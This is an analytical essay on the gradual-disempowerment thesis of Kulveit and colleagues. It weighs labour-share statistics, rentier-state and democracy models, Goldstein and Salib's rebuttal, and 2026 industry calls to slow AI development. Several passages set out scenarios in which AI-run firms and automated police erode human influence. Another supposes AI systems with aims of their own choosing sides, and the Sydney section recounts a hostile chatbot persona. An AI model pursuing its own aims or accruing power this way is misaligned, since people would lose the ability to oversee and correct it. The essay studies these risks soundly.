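Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures to mean that the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas all want her money, which she has mainly because an employer pays for her work.

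Competition could break this circle. A firm that has people check every decision may lose customers to a faster one that lets AI decide. Employers also pay taxes on their staff and follow rules about wages and safety, while few such rules apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, fewer learn it, so the replacement comes sooner.

People could lose influence this way while getting richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy is booming. The first can lead to the second. Suppose people receive all of an economy's income of 100 and use all of its land. Later the economy grows to 1,000, but people receive only 150 and companies run by AI receive the rest. If people and companies each spend a fifth of their income on land, people can rent only 15% of it. Their income has risen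 by half, but they have lost 85% of their land to data centres and power stations. Even if entertainment and medicine were very cheap by then, people could struggle to get enough food, because growing food takes land.

### What the labour-share figures measure

Employee pay and benefits came to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is everything that people and firms earn from production, and in theory it equals GDP. The 49.6% figure and the 60% figure for labour's share measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the share has fallen from 60% to below half.

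The 60% figure comes from the Penn World Table, a database for comparing countries, which treats part of self-employed people's earnings as pay for their labour. The 49.6% figure covers only employees, so if a plumber leaves her firm to work for herself, her earnings drop out of it even though she does the same work. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports another measure, which covers businesses other than farms.

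| Measure | Latest figure | Earlier figures |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP, including the self-employed | About 60% | About 60% for over a century |
| Employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income | 49.6% (third quarter of 2026) | 58.4% in 1970, 51.9% in 2024 |
| Labour's share of nonfarm business output | 52.8% (second quarter of 2026) | 60% to 66% for much of the period after 1945 |

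Employee pay has never reached 60% of gross domestic income in the annual figures in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes. The figures start in 1929, when the share was 49.5%. If the share for 2026 is below half, it will be the first year below half since then.

Both American measures have fallen, but AI can't explain most of the fall. Employee pay dropped from 56.6% of income in 2000 to 52.3% in 2012, long before language models could do office work. The drop of 2.3 points since 2024 is also slightly smaller than the one between 2020 and 2022. Economists disagree about how much of the long decline comes from automation, weaker bargaining power or changes in how businesses record income.

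Not all the money goes to shareholders either. Corporate profits rose from 6% of income in 1980 to nearly 12% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). But ITIF, a technology policy think tank, reports that rental income grew by 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, compared with 68% for wages and salaries. Rental income in the national accounts includes the rent that homeowners would earn if they let out their homes, so some of it goes to people who also work. Cole's *A Walkthrough of Gross Domestic Income* puts business taxes and the replacement of worn-out equipment at about a quarter of the total. If equipment wears out faster, labour's share can fall without making anyone richer.

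Employees' pay can also rise while their share of income falls. They received 51.4% of income in the third quarter of 2025. If total income grew by 6% over the following year and their share fell to 49.6%, their pay would still rise by about 2%. That would not refute Kulveit and colleagues, because in their simplified path wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete.

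Consumer spending has been fairly stable even though employees' share of income fell by nearly five points between 2000 and 2024, which counts against part of the paper's account. Pensioners and shareholders buy coffee too, so an economy can go on serving consumers while fewer of them live on wages, though this changes whose wants count most.

### A state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers

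A government funded by taxes on its people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and willing to pay. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers did much to make states responsive to their people. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to become less responsive if AI comes to produce most of what they can tax.

Their analogy is the rentier state, which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. Suppose a government collects 100 a year. If 90 comes from taxes on millions of workers, a general refusal to work would bankrupt it. If 90 instead comes from oil wells run by a few thousand people, the government can use some of the money to buy the loyalty of the army and leading families, and give less attention to everyone else.

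Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse to fire on a crowd or stand aside while it storms the palace. Automated police could not refuse unless someone gave them that ability, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they began. AI could also draft and apply laws too complicated for people to follow. Daily life might improve at first, with less crime and corruption and better public services, while citizens lost their means of objecting.

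### Customs that can spread without people

In the village where everyone wears a heavy collar, punishment keeps a useless custom going. But a custom that starved the villagers would disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for living people to carry beliefs and practices has always limited how much harm a culture can do. AI systems can now write stories, give advice and talk to one another, so an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people.

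Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney is therefore a pattern that has lasted partly because machines can reproduce it. But it first spread because people found it fascinating. It also did little harm, and companies now adjust their models to keep it from reappearing.

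Hanson worries that selection on customs has become too weak, while Kulveit and colleagues worry that a new kind of selection will replace the old one. They think human culture might survive but have little influence over society. Many Indigenous artists in North America, for example, have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. People might also stop minding, since someone who grew up with an AI companion may sincerely prefer it to a human friend.

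### How trouble in one system spreads to another

One reply is that a healthy state can correct an unhealthy economy. Suppose workers earn 60 and owners earn 40 before automation. Afterward, total income is 300, but workers earn only 15 and owners earn 285. If the government takes half of the owners' income and gives it to the workers, the workers have 157.5, which is more than half of all income and over two and a half times what they had before.

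But nine-tenths of that money now comes from the tax. If the owners got it repealed, the workers would have 15, a quarter of what they started with. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Redistribution repairs the economy, but it makes people depend on the state while the state depends less on them. The owners would gain 142.5 from repeal, so they have a strong reason to lobby for it. They could also pay for advertising and entertainment that made the tax unpopular. Tobacco companies once tried to influence both governments and public attitudes in these ways.

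Competition between countries makes correction harder. MacInnes and co-authors wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of important decisions and giving people AI delegates to represent them. But they say nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

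### Goldstein and Salib's reply

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib compare such forecasts to Marx's prediction of a crisis. They think his prediction failed because he projected real trends forward but left out how people would respond through markets and governments. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have guessed that a coal miner's descendant would work as an ultrasound technician, and Goldstein and Salib think it is equally hard to foresee how free societies will adapt to AI.

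That example fits past automation better than the case at issue. The technician prospered because an employer needed her, and Kulveit and colleagues think employers may stop needing people. But the rest of the reply doesn't depend on new jobs. Voters don't want to starve, and if AI displaced most workers, those workers would be a large share of the electorate. They could vote for redistribution, as in the example above, and would then remain the main customers for whatever AI produced.

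Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose work Kulveit and colleagues rely on, used the term "rentier state" for countries that live on income from abroad and need few people to collect it. The government typically owns the oil in these countries. If citizens owned the AI, the government would need their cooperation to collect taxes, and they could threaten to shut down production. Norway has a lot of oil money and still responds to its voters.

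This criticism of the analogy is fair, but people are protected only if many of them own AI. If only a few people own it, the government depends on them. Goldstein and Salib answer that a majority could easily vote to tax or seize a company that owned all the AI, and that redistribution would spread ownership. The company might be harder to seize if it also ran the police computers. Norway's example offers only limited reassurance, because the country was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes.

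Early owners can also lose their position, as Standard Oil did. In a 2025 essay cited by Kulveit and colleagues, Millidge points out that England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but lost power to entrepreneurs. If wealth passes to whoever uses it best, and AI systems come to use it best, people who live on income from shares may lose power as the aristocrats did.

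### Could people still earn a living?

AI that is better than people at everything wouldn't necessarily make human work worthless. Suppose an hour of AI time can either produce drug research worth £1,000 or give ten children a lesson each, while a human tutor can teach one child in an hour. If there isn't enough AI time to do all the research of this value, each hour of it spent on lessons gives up £1,000 of research, or £100 per child. The tutor can therefore charge up to £100 an hour, even though the AI can teach ten times as many children in that time.

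If AI time became so plentiful that its best remaining use was worth only £10 an hour, the tutor could charge at most £1. Her pay depends on how scarce AI time is, and Goldstein and Salib add that the reason for the scarcity matters. If land limits the supply of AI because power stations compete with farms for it, the price of her food rises along with her wage. They also mention that people may prefer human work for its own sake and pay more for it as they get richer. But explaining a task to a person might one day take an AI system more time than the help would save.

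These possibilities make a complete collapse of wages less certain than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but they do less to preserve workers' influence over society. A tutor earning £100 an hour lives well, but if all human work made up 2% of the economy, a general strike would reduce output by only about 2%.

### Did past corrections depend on workers' power?

Goldstein and Salib give two accounts of why democracies look after their people. One, which political scientists call selectorate theory, is based on what leaders need to stay in office. Suppose a leader has 1,000 to spend, on either cash for supporters or a sewer worth 2 to every resident. If ten nobles keep him in power, he can give each of them 100, which they will prefer to a sewer. If he needs a thousand voters, cash comes to only 1 each, so he builds the sewer. This reasoning works even if the voters have no jobs, but only if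 votes decide who governs.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give the other account, which explains how people get the vote. Suppose the rich receive 80 a year and the poor 20. A successful revolt would give the poor 60 a year from then on, because fighting would destroy the rest of the 100, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. In a year when a revolt has two chances in three of succeeding, it is worth an average of 40 a year to the poor. The rich would be willing to promise them that much. But when the chance of success later falls to one in ten, a revolt is worth only 6, and the rich can break their promise. The poor know this, so they don't believe the promise. Giving them the vote makes it credible, because a majority then sets the taxes, and taking the vote back would require a coup or broad consent.

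If automated police kept the chance of a successful revolt at one in ten every year, the rich in this example would never have a reason to share power. Goldstein and Salib reply that the chance might rise instead, because new technology could give ordinary people access to powerful weapons. They add that AI systems may have aims of their own and might side with people who want redistribution. Neither possibility is very reassuring, because a government that feared such weapons would have a strong reason to watch everyone closely, and nobody knows which side the AI systems would take.

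History suggests that workers' power did much to win them better treatment. Wages rose as factories needed more workers. Bismarck introduced health insurance and pensions in Germany in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from the socialists. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, near the end of a war it fought with millions of conscripts. Strikes have also protected democracy. When rebel troops seized Berlin in 1920, a general strike helped bring down their government within days.

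Being needed has never been enough to give people a say, however. The slaveholding South depended on enslaved people's labour but gave them no say, because owners could force them to work. Workers gain influence from being able to refuse. People can also do well without being able to strike, as pensioners do in most rich democracies, where politicians hesitate to cut pensions because pensioners vote. In an automated economy nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position, and together they would be a formidable majority at an election. Today's pensioners have a further protection, though. A government that cancelled elections and stopped their pensions would need officials and soldiers to enforce the decision, and many of those have elderly parents.

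Past corrections therefore relied on workers' power more to win and defend the vote than to use it. Goldstein and Salib give good reasons to expect a working democracy to feed its citizens after their jobs disappear. Their case is weaker if someone tries to end the democracy, because that person may no longer need soldiers or workers to cooperate.

AI could also give people new kinds of power. Goldstein and Salib cite a 2025 paper by Shahidi and co-authors on a "Coasean singularity", in which bargaining becomes almost free. The ten million consumers who couldn't organise against an import rule might each have an AI agent, and these agents could pool small contributions and negotiate with the producers. The agents resemble the delegates that Kulveit and colleagues recommend. They would help people make better use of the money and votes they have, but wouldn't replace any they had lost.

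### The calls for a slowdown

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for tools to pace development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the petition, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objected that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other on 12 September.

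The chief executives repeated the call on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarises their proposals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. They warned that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

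These calls are mainly about losing control of AI systems, not about jobs or wages, so they test the larger argument only indirectly. But they show whether companies can resist competitive pressure that their own leaders consider dangerous, and whether a democracy will help them.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats the race as a collective trap. Suppose two laboratories each get 8 if both slow down and 5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Whatever the other does, each laboratory does better by racing, so both race and get 5. If a law made both slow down and the paperwork took 1 from each, both would get 7. On this reading, the companies are asking for the same assurance that families in the pledge societies had, that others will change too.

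David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that compliance costs much the same for any developer, so large companies can afford it and start-ups can't. A $20 million audit takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also notes that the biggest laboratories already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require.

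Both readings can be correct, because a law might free the large companies from a race and also shut out their smaller competitors. The details of a proposal are better evidence than the motives behind it. A limit on the most advanced models would give rivals time to catch up, so a market leader seeking only to protect its position would have little reason to want one. Compulsory audits for every developer would suit incumbents much better. Lawmakers could audit only the largest models, which would answer much of Sacks's objection, but safety advocates point out that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and alter.

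Anthropic has also slowed down a little on its own, delaying the training of its next model by six weeks and pushing back its release schedule, according to VandeHei and Allen. It gave something up by doing this, which makes its concern more believable, but six weeks is also about the longest delay a company trapped in a race could manage. Kulveit and colleagues cited AI companies' opposition to regulation as an example of the incentives they feared. Some of those companies are now asking for regulation, which counts against the example, but they are still racing, which fits the broader argument.

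PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month, but eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal there were no new federal laws on AI. That is too soon to judge a democracy's response. The British Parliament passed its first factory act in 1802, appointed inspectors in 1833 and limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day only in 1847. Throughout those 45 years the mills still needed their workers. If AI replaced most workers within ten years, a correction that took 45 years would come after they had lost the power to strike for it.
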